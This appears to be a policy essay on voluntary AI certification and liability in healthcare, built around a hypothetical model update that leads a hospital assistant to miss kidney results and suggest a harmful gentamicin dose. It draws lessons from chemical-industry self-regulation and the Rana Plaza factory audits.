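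The certification also allows very different levels of caution. Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, reports that the Joint Commission designed it for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics. CHAI wants each hospital to interpret the playbooks for its own context, and a programme director at Mercy Health praised them for letting organisations adapt governance to their own "risk tolerance". As with ISO/IEC 42001, two certified hospitals could therefore accept very different error rates.

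### A framework of the hospital's own

Hackensack Meridian Health, the 18-hospital New Jersey system that received the first certificate, had already written its own rules, an internal framework it has used for four years. Staff weigh every AI tool against seven "governance pillars" before it reaches patients, and a dedicated team evaluates the options. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) says it monitors its tools for safety, performance, risks and possible bias.

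Certification took Hackensack Meridian three weeks, but it had done most of the work beforehand, so its timeline is a poor guide for Northfield.

| | Shared guidance and certification | The hospital's own framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The guidance and playbooks are public; the certification fee depends on the organisation's type and size | Expert staff have to write the framework and keep it current |
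| Fit with local practice | General, so the hospital has to adapt it | Can match the hospital's patients, staff and record system |
| Demands on vendors | Many hospitals ask for similar information | As strict as the hospital likes, if vendors accept |
| Comparability | Common headings, with different limits beneath them | Low, unless the hospital publishes its criteria and results |

For a hospital like Northfield, the shared guidance is the better choice on both cost and bargaining power. Like the clinics that pooled their questions to Company Y, small hospitals have more influence if they all ask for the same thing, such as CHAI's model card, which the guidance recommends. Hackensack Meridian, a system with 18 hospitals, is in a different position. Its assessor chose to examine a long, extensively negotiated contract with a major corporate partner.

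Northfield still needs some rules of its own. Suppose a nearby clinic sends it 30 patients a week, each with a folder of scanned letters. Northfield could adopt the national playbooks and add a page of local requirements, including the error rate it will accept and a test on 50 local records with scanned letters before it accepts any update. This would cost far less than writing a complete framework, and it would cover the scanned letters, which general guidance is most likely to miss.

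Comparing hospitals may become harder as certificates multiply. URAC, another accreditation body, made its first three health-care AI awards in August 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). In December the American College of Radiology launched a separate programme for radiology facilities, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Specialised schemes can assess a particular kind of tool better. But if each has its own definitions, a hospital board will struggle to tell whether a neighbouring hospital with a different certificate is more careful or merely applied to a different body.

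### An update and an injury

In March, Cedar replaces the model behind Rowan's assistant with a newer one that is cheaper and does better on most tests. Rowan runs its usual checks, sees a higher average score and approves the update. But the new model is worse at reading scanned letters. It misses 25% of the results that appear only in those letters, up from 8%.

Three weeks later a doctor at Northfield treats a 71-year-old man for a serious infection. A scanned letter from the clinic shows that his kidneys work poorly. The summary leaves this out, and the assistant suggests a full dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that builds up in the body when the kidneys are weak. The doctor accepts the suggestion, and the man loses much of his hearing.

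The EU's rules might not have caught this either. Paul and Nandy give the example of a financial advice chatbot whose rate of false statements rises from 4% to 9% after a company rebuilds the collection of documents the chatbot consults. The model hasn't changed, so the company doesn't treat the rebuild as a "substantial modification", and nobody repeats the assessment. Rowan replaced the whole model, which is a stronger case for a new assessment, but Rowan would have a financial reason to argue against one.

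Paul and Nandy propose automatic checks that run whenever any part of a system changes. In two trials, their set of 43 checks reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit with about 75% less work. Two trials of their own tool are limited evidence, but a vendor could try the idea cheaply.

### Finding the cause

To show that the update was responsible, an investigator would need the patient's record as it stood that day and both versions of the model. She would run the record through each version perhaps 20 times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If the old version mentioned the kidney result in 18 runs and the new one in 9, the update would be the likely cause.

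No single organisation has everything she needs:

| | What it has | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | The letter, and the dose she accepted | Any sign that the model had changed |
| Northfield | The patient's record, and a log of the suggestion | The model's version number, unless the contract requires Rowan to log it |
| Rowan | Its own software and test results | Reports from the ward, and the old model if Cedar has retired it |
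| Cedar | Both models | The patient's record, and any reason to look |

The contract could solve much of this. Northfield could require a version number in every log entry, and Rowan could ask Cedar to keep each old model available for six months after replacing it.

Under the shared guidance, Northfield would report the injury to Rowan and could also send a report, without names, to an independent safety organisation. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) describes one such organisation, which began accepting reports of AI errors in August 2026.

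Shared reporting is especially useful to small hospitals. Suppose Northfield gets 400 dose suggestions a week, and the update raises serious errors from one a week to four. If staff notice and report one error in four, Northfield's reports rise from about one a month to one a week, which a manager could attribute to chance. Across 50 similar hospitals, reports would rise from about 12 a week to 50. An analyst would almost certainly notice that increase if the reports included the product's name and version.

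The Joint Commission and CHAI want this reporting to be voluntary and confidential, partly to avoid regulation that might hold back innovation. Confidentiality probably encourages hospitals to admit mistakes, but it also prevents the patient from using the reports to find out whether Northfield had seen the problem before.

Northfield's own rules could have prevented the injury. On a test of 50 local records, each containing one important result in a scanned letter, the old model would have missed about four results and the new one about 12 or 13, so Northfield could have rejected the update in March. But another hospital's private framework might not include such a test, and if that hospital relied on its framework alone, it would also have no shared reports to learn from.

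### Who would answer for it

The patient would probably sue Northfield, and perhaps the doctor. Northfield would claim against Rowan under their contract, but could recover no more than the cap allows. Rowan would then try to claim against Cedar, but Rowan had accepted the model "as is". Most of the cost could therefore stay with the hospital, which knew less about the update than either company.

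The patient might also try to sue the companies directly. Participants in Norhashim's roundtable discussed whether a developer is more like a supplier of raw materials or a manufacturer of components. Cedar would prefer the first comparison, since a steel mill isn't usually liable for a badly designed bridge. The second seems closer here, because Cedar designed the change to the model and was in the best position to explain it. But a court might well put more of the blame on Rowan for choosing to use a general-purpose model for drug doses.

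Northfield's choice of framework would change the evidence but wouldn't settle the case. If Northfield followed the shared guidance, its lawyers could argue that it did what the profession recommends. The patient's lawyers could use the same text against a hospital that ignored it. If Northfield had promised in its own framework to test every update and then skipped one, the broken promise would hurt its defense. This could tempt hospitals to promise little, as California's SB 53 may tempt developers. The certificate wouldn't directly help the patient, because it covers the hospital's processes and provides no compensation.

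Once the high-risk rules apply, the Dublin hospital would have to report a serious incident to Rowan and to the authorities, and Rowan would be accountable to those authorities as the provider. American rules for medical devices that use generative AI are less settled. The American Hospital Association's *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026) shows that the Food and Drug Administration was still taking advice on possible frameworks in October.

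*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The organisation using the AI would remain primarily responsible. On that basis, Northfield would be responsible for a staff rule that nobody could follow and for accepting an update without a local test. Rowan would be responsible for relying on an average score when it already knew that scanned letters were a weak point, and Cedar for any change it knew about and didn't disclose. The doctor would have a fairly small share of the responsibility. Microsoft funded the research, but the proposal doesn't appear to favour the company, since it would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft.

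### The accountability horizon

The accountability horizon is the point in a supply chain beyond which a person or organisation can no longer see who did what. The doctor can see no further than Northfield's staff rules. Northfield can see Rowan, and can see Cedar only if Rowan names it. Cedar can see that Rowan uses its model, but not what happens on the ward. The patient can see the least. Hackensack Meridian tells patients they can ask their care team how AI may support their care, which is good practice, but the team can explain only what the hospital knows.

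Contracts can extend this view one company at a time. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that vendors list all the outside AI services, models and data providers they use, and pass security and privacy requirements on to their subcontractors. With such terms, Northfield would know that its assistant depends on Cedar and would hear when that changed.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk may stay hidden from the organisation that uses the AI. A supplier may keep it secret for commercial reasons, may not know about it, or may have supplied a part that becomes dangerous only in combination with others. Disclosure deals with secrecy, but a company can't disclose what it doesn't know. In March, Cedar didn't know that its new model would read Rowan's scanned letters badly, and Rowan didn't check. Someone had to test the assembled product on real records, and Northfield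 was best placed to do so because it had them.

Gardhouse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the EU AI Act. They argue that providers' disclosure duties don't adequately deal with responsibility shared by many parties, and that AI agents widen the knowledge gaps between developers, vendors and deployers. If an agent ordered the gentamicin by itself, the doctor would not even glance at the screen first.

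Real supply chains are usually more complicated than Northfield's. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents about 36 major model providers, dated November 2022 to October 2026. The resulting network contains about 9,700 organisations. They describe it as a network because many organisations play several roles and some links are circular, as when user data goes back to improve a developer's model. Rowan might rent computers from a cloud company that also trains a rival model, buy speech recognition from a second vendor and sell through the company that runs Northfield's patient records. An investigator would then have to question six or seven organisations instead of three.

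The map covers large model providers most densely and leaves out private deals, so it is a better guide to the top of the chain than to the bottom. When Cen and colleagues dropped organisations that appeared in fewer than three entries, only 4,520 remained, so more than half of the network is thinly documented. A contract between a small vendor and a 300-bed hospital would probably not appear. Northfield therefore has to map its own chain, starting by listing its AI tools and asking each vendor whose model its product uses.

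## Evidence from chemical plants and clothing factories

Nobody yet knows whether hospitals with an AI certificate harm fewer patients, because the Joint Commission's scheme began only in June 2026. Most other AI standards are nearly as new. But chemical makers and clothing companies have worked under voluntary standards for decades, so researchers have had time to study the results.

### Responsible Care and pollution

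In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. At the end of the decade the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste without specifying by how much, so a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so.

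In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using data on the toxic releases that plants had to report to the federal government whether or not they belonged to the programme. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's releases with those expected of a plant of its size making similar products.

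Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, as were those that polluted more than others in the same line of business. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its weighted releases by nearly half, but most of the acceleration in cuts after 1990 came from companies outside the programme.

When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it had little data. The safest conclusion is that the study found no sign that membership helped.

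Companies also choose whether to join, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. A company that is struggling with pollution might join to get advice, and would then compare badly with non-members even if the advice was good. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) deals with this partly by looking at a company's other plants. Suppose Dow Chemical joins because of political pressure on a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant joins too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Plants like that one give a better idea of the effect of membership itself.

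Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership in the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out between three and four years of ordinary progress. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because an earlier draft with fewer plants found increases of 7–9%, and only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the later study found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

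King and Lenox suggest that a safety programme could make companies dirtier because membership can act as a "smoke screen". If every member displays the same logo, neighbours and investors can't easily pick out the worst ones, which may then face less pressure and spend less on cleaning up. A certificate for AI management could similarly protect Birch, the vendor with the 5% error rate.

### Why accidents fell when pollution didn't

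In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for safety. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimate that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

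This estimate relies heavily on a statistical correction. Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The programme looks effective only because the model predicts that members would otherwise have had 4.31, almost four times the non-members' rate. The result is also significant only at the 10% level, a looser test than researchers usually prefer. Matching member plants with similar plants outside the programme instead gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but perhaps far fewer than the headline estimate.

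Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to what each improvement costs and who benefits. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and managers can often prevent accidents by paying closer attention. Responsible Care encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regular meetings. Cutting pollution usually takes expensive new equipment, and the law didn't restrict several of the chemicals, so a company that released less of them saved no money.

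The safety benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. Either the programme helped mainly in its first years or the rest of the industry caught up. The law was also catching up with the programme, as government rules covered 13% of its activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

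### What compulsory certification changed

Campaigners had doubted early on that members kept their promises. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member facilities to ask nine questions about safety and environmental policies that the programme required them to make public. Only about 19 answered all nine, based on percentages given by Li and colleagues. In 1996 the association added reviews by other companies in the industry. When the campaigners tried again in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information.

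The association then made outside certification compulsory from 2005, after critics had asked for something similar for years. Independent auditors had to visit headquarters and plants. Every member had to complete its first audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

Adding third-party certification to a voluntary program made no measurable difference to pollution or accidents at chemical plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect. Both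 studies could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

The most likely reason is that auditors checked whether a company had a management system and was making progress, but the standard set no limit on pollution. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same gap, so these discouraging results are the most relevant evidence available on what AI certificates of that kind might achieve.

However, Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, the general standard for environmental management, which found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Companies usually choose to adopt ISO 14001, whereas Responsible Care required every member to be certified, including those that had joined to use its logo. Certification may therefore work better for companies that already want to improve.

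The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24% fall in the most serious category of process safety events since 2017. But the figures cover only members, so they can't show whether companies outside the programme improved just as much.

Nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. King and Lenox describe how the American industry's own institute twice passed its assessments of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute also had few members that hardly competed with one another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also a small group, but they compete fiercely. Their planned standards body, unlike FINRA, has no regulator to which it can report companies.

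### The audits at Rana Plaza

Clothing companies rarely own the factories that make their clothes. Instead, many write codes of conduct for their suppliers on matters such as working hours, child labour and fire safety, and pay outside firms to check that the suppliers comply.

These codes can do very little for the workers they describe. In 2007 campaigners sued Wal-Mart in California on behalf of suppliers' workers, arguing that the company had not upheld its code's overtime rules. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) reports that Wal-Mart acknowledged the code was there to protect its own reputation, which meant the workers had no standing to sue. A developer's safety framework could raise the same problem, because the public may read it as a promise that an injured person can't necessarily enforce.

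On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka in Bangladesh. The bank, shops and offices on the lower floors stayed closed the next day. Several thousand garment workers went in to work because they had no strong union to help them refuse. The building collapsed and killed 1,138 people.

Auditors had audited two of the building's factories against the standard of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a platform that many clothing companies share. The German firm TÜV Rheinland inspected one of them, Phantom Apparels, in June 2012. *More for show than safety*, by the human rights group ECCHR, says the audit report described the building's construction quality as good, although assessing the structure may not have been part of the auditor's job. ECCHR also alleges that the auditor missed child labour and forced overtime. ECCHR helped bring a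 complaint against TÜV Rheinland, so this is one side's account.

The complaint went to Germany's National Contact Point under the OECD Guidelines. According to OECD Watch, the case ran from 2016 to 2018, and both sides accepted mediation but could not agree. The contact point then recommended talks about publishing audit reports and whether factory owners should pay for audits. Those are sensible subjects, but the survivors had asked for money for psychological treatment.

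The auditors at Rana Plaza were applying a shared standard, so bespoke rules alone don't explain the failure. A buyer who read the report would have learned something about working conditions but been wrongly reassured about the walls. A simple remedy would be for every audit report to list what the auditor did not examine. If Rowan's AI assistant came with a report that listed scanned documents as unexamined, Northfield would know to test the assistant on them.

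### Two responses to one disaster

In 2012, campaigners proposed a binding safety agreement for Bangladesh, but it needed four companies to sign and fewer were willing. In May 2013, weeks after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed, companies quickly began joining a similar agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, and more than 200 eventually joined. Some American companies, led by Gap and Wal-Mart, objected to the Accord being legally binding and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July.

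Donaghey and Reinecke compared the two through 69 interviews, site visits and published documents:

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 200 companies, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions | 29 companies, all but one from North America |
| Who decides | Companies and unions, with the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, in the chair | A board of company representatives and outside experts; unions only advise |
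| Factory inspections | 1,454 | 662 |
| Inspection reports | Public | Public |
| Factories closed after the first inspections | 16 | 8, of which 4 were shared with the Accord |
| Suppliers cut off by September 2016 | 41 | 97 |
| Hold over member companies | Binding arbitration, which courts in a company's home country can enforce | Fees are legally binding, but there is no binding arbitration |

The two groups inspected factories in much the same way. Many factories supplied members of both groups, so the two agreed on common standards based on Bangladesh's building code and accepted each other's reports on shared factories. Inspectors feared an immediate threat to life at 34 of the Accord's factories and referred these cases to a government panel. Eighteen of the factories reopened after repairs, eight moved to other premises and eight shut down.

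Surprisingly, the voluntary Alliance cut off a larger share of its suppliers than the Accord did. The Alliance's 97 suspensions equal about 15% of its inspections, while the Accord's 41 equal about 3%. The Alliance may have been stricter, or the Accord may have been better at getting owners to make repairs. The Accord's members had also promised to keep buying from Bangladesh at the same volume for two years, which gave owners a reason to invest. The suspension figures don't show which explanation is right, and the study doesn't measure how many injuries either body prevented.

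The Accord and the Alliance differed mainly in how they enforced promises. Under the Accord, a union could take a clothing company to arbitration. If a factory punished workers for raising safety concerns, every Accord company had to stop buying from it, but each Alliance company could decide for itself. The Alliance added a rule against such reprisals only after nine months, at the request of its labour advisers. That rule protected only workers who faced "an imminent and serious danger", whereas under the Accord a worker had only to believe that the building was unsafe.

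Donaghey and Reinecke think that competition between the two bodies raised standards, because the Alliance's members knew critics would compare them with the Accord. This is a good argument for having more than one AI standard, provided outsiders can see the differences. Competition wouldn't have raised standards if both bodies had kept their reports private.

### Quick help or bargaining power

The Alliance helped workers faster. It paid workers at closed factories up to two months' wages from a central fund, often within days, and left the employer to pay another two. The Accord wanted the employer to pay everything, which could mean four to six months' wages, but unions had to negotiate for it. When the study was written, workers at one of the eight factories that had closed permanently had received the full amount, workers at three had received two or three months' wages, and the other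 four cases were unresolved. A smaller sum paid within days may well be worth more to a worker with rent due than a larger one paid later.

Complaints followed a similar pattern. The Alliance's telephone helpline took 98,580 calls in a little over two years, about a fifth of them on safety. Workers could call anonymously, and most called from outside the factory. The Accord received only 67 formal complaints by October 2016, but it had the power to act on them. When a factory in Dhaka forced out nine workers who had complained, the Accord ordered the owner to take them back and pay their lost wages. He took more than six months to comply, and did so because he would otherwise have lost every Accord customer.

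At another factory, a supplier to the supermarket chain Lidl, managers dismissed 48 workers who had attended a meeting about safety. The Accord ordered the factory to reinstate them, but negotiations ended in violence and the owner closed the factory. The workers received severance pay but lost their jobs. So the Accord's main penalty could hurt the people it was meant to protect, just as withdrawing a faulty AI product could hurt a hospital that depends on it.

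Workers without a union found the Accord's complaints process difficult to use, and only 65 of about 1,500 factories had a registered union at the time of the disaster. The best arrangement would probably combine the Alliance's helpline and emergency fund with the Accord's power over companies.

Even a strict standard protects people only from the dangers it covers. The Accord began with structural, electrical and fire safety. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design* reports that the Accord started a trial of boiler inspections after a boiler exploded at the Multifabs factory in 2017. An earlier warning came in 2014, when a union complaint that included a boiler explosion began the dispute at Lidl's supplier.

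### Shared bodies that companies control

The Accord was unusual among multi-stakeholder initiatives. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that studies these initiatives, reviewed 40 of them in 2020 and concluded that they had not been effective at holding companies to account or protecting people's rights. Campaigners do not gain any power over companies just by sitting on a committee.

One reply is that these bodies have other uses, such as building trust and spreading good practice, which MSI Integrity accepts. That may be enough for a body that only gives advice, but not for one whose logo reassures customers. A stronger reply is that the Accord was also a shared body, and a union could still force a company into arbitration. Wal-Mart's own code gave workers even less than the bodies in the review did. The review is therefore a reason to check a body's powers before joining it, not for each company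 to write its own rules.

The equivalent of the Accord for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be a contract in which each developer agrees to binding arbitration if it breaks a common rule. Outside groups would also need the right to bring a case, and neither the contract nor this right would require a new law.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Factory inspectors had three advantages that AI auditors often lack. They could see many of the dangers, such as a cracked column or a locked fire exit, and they knew how to fix them because engineers had worked out most of the remedies long ago. A repaired column also usually stays repaired, whereas Cedar can replace the model behind a hospital's assistant overnight. An inspection every year or two may be reasonable for a building but is too infrequent for a model that changes every few months.

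Some AI hazards, like a locked factory exit, can be found by inspection and fixed. An auditor can check whether agents under test can reach the open internet, whether a product's logs record the model's version, and whether staff can switch the system off. For problems like these, a standards body could copy the Accord almost directly by inspecting, publishing the results, setting a deadline for repairs and penalising members that miss it. It couldn't do this for misaligned AI, because there is no agreed test for misalignment yet, let alone a way to repair it.

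Most customers also have less power over their suppliers in AI than in clothing. A clothing company can ruin a factory by taking its orders elsewhere, so 200 companies acting together could make factory owners take their demands seriously. In AI the largest companies are often the suppliers, so pressure from customers would have to come mainly from governments and large cloud companies.

The chemical studies suggest that voluntary AI standards are most likely to work where companies themselves lose from the failures the standards prevent. A vendor whose marking tool makes obvious mistakes will lose schools as customers, so it has a selfish reason to follow a good standard on accuracy. A developer gains much less from preventing a biological attack, because most of the harm would fall on people who never bought its product, like the people living downwind of a chemical plant. Companies are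 likely to need outside enforcement most for risks that fall mainly on other people.

King and Lenox could do their study only because the law made members and non-members report the same chemicals in the same way, starting before the programme existed. AI has nothing comparable. Such a comparison may never be possible for frontier developers, because only about a dozen companies have safety frameworks and the worst events are very rare. It is more feasible for hospitals and schools, since there are thousands of them. If the Joint Commission wants to know in 2030 whether its certificate protects patients, hospitals with and without one need to start counting AI errors in the same way now.
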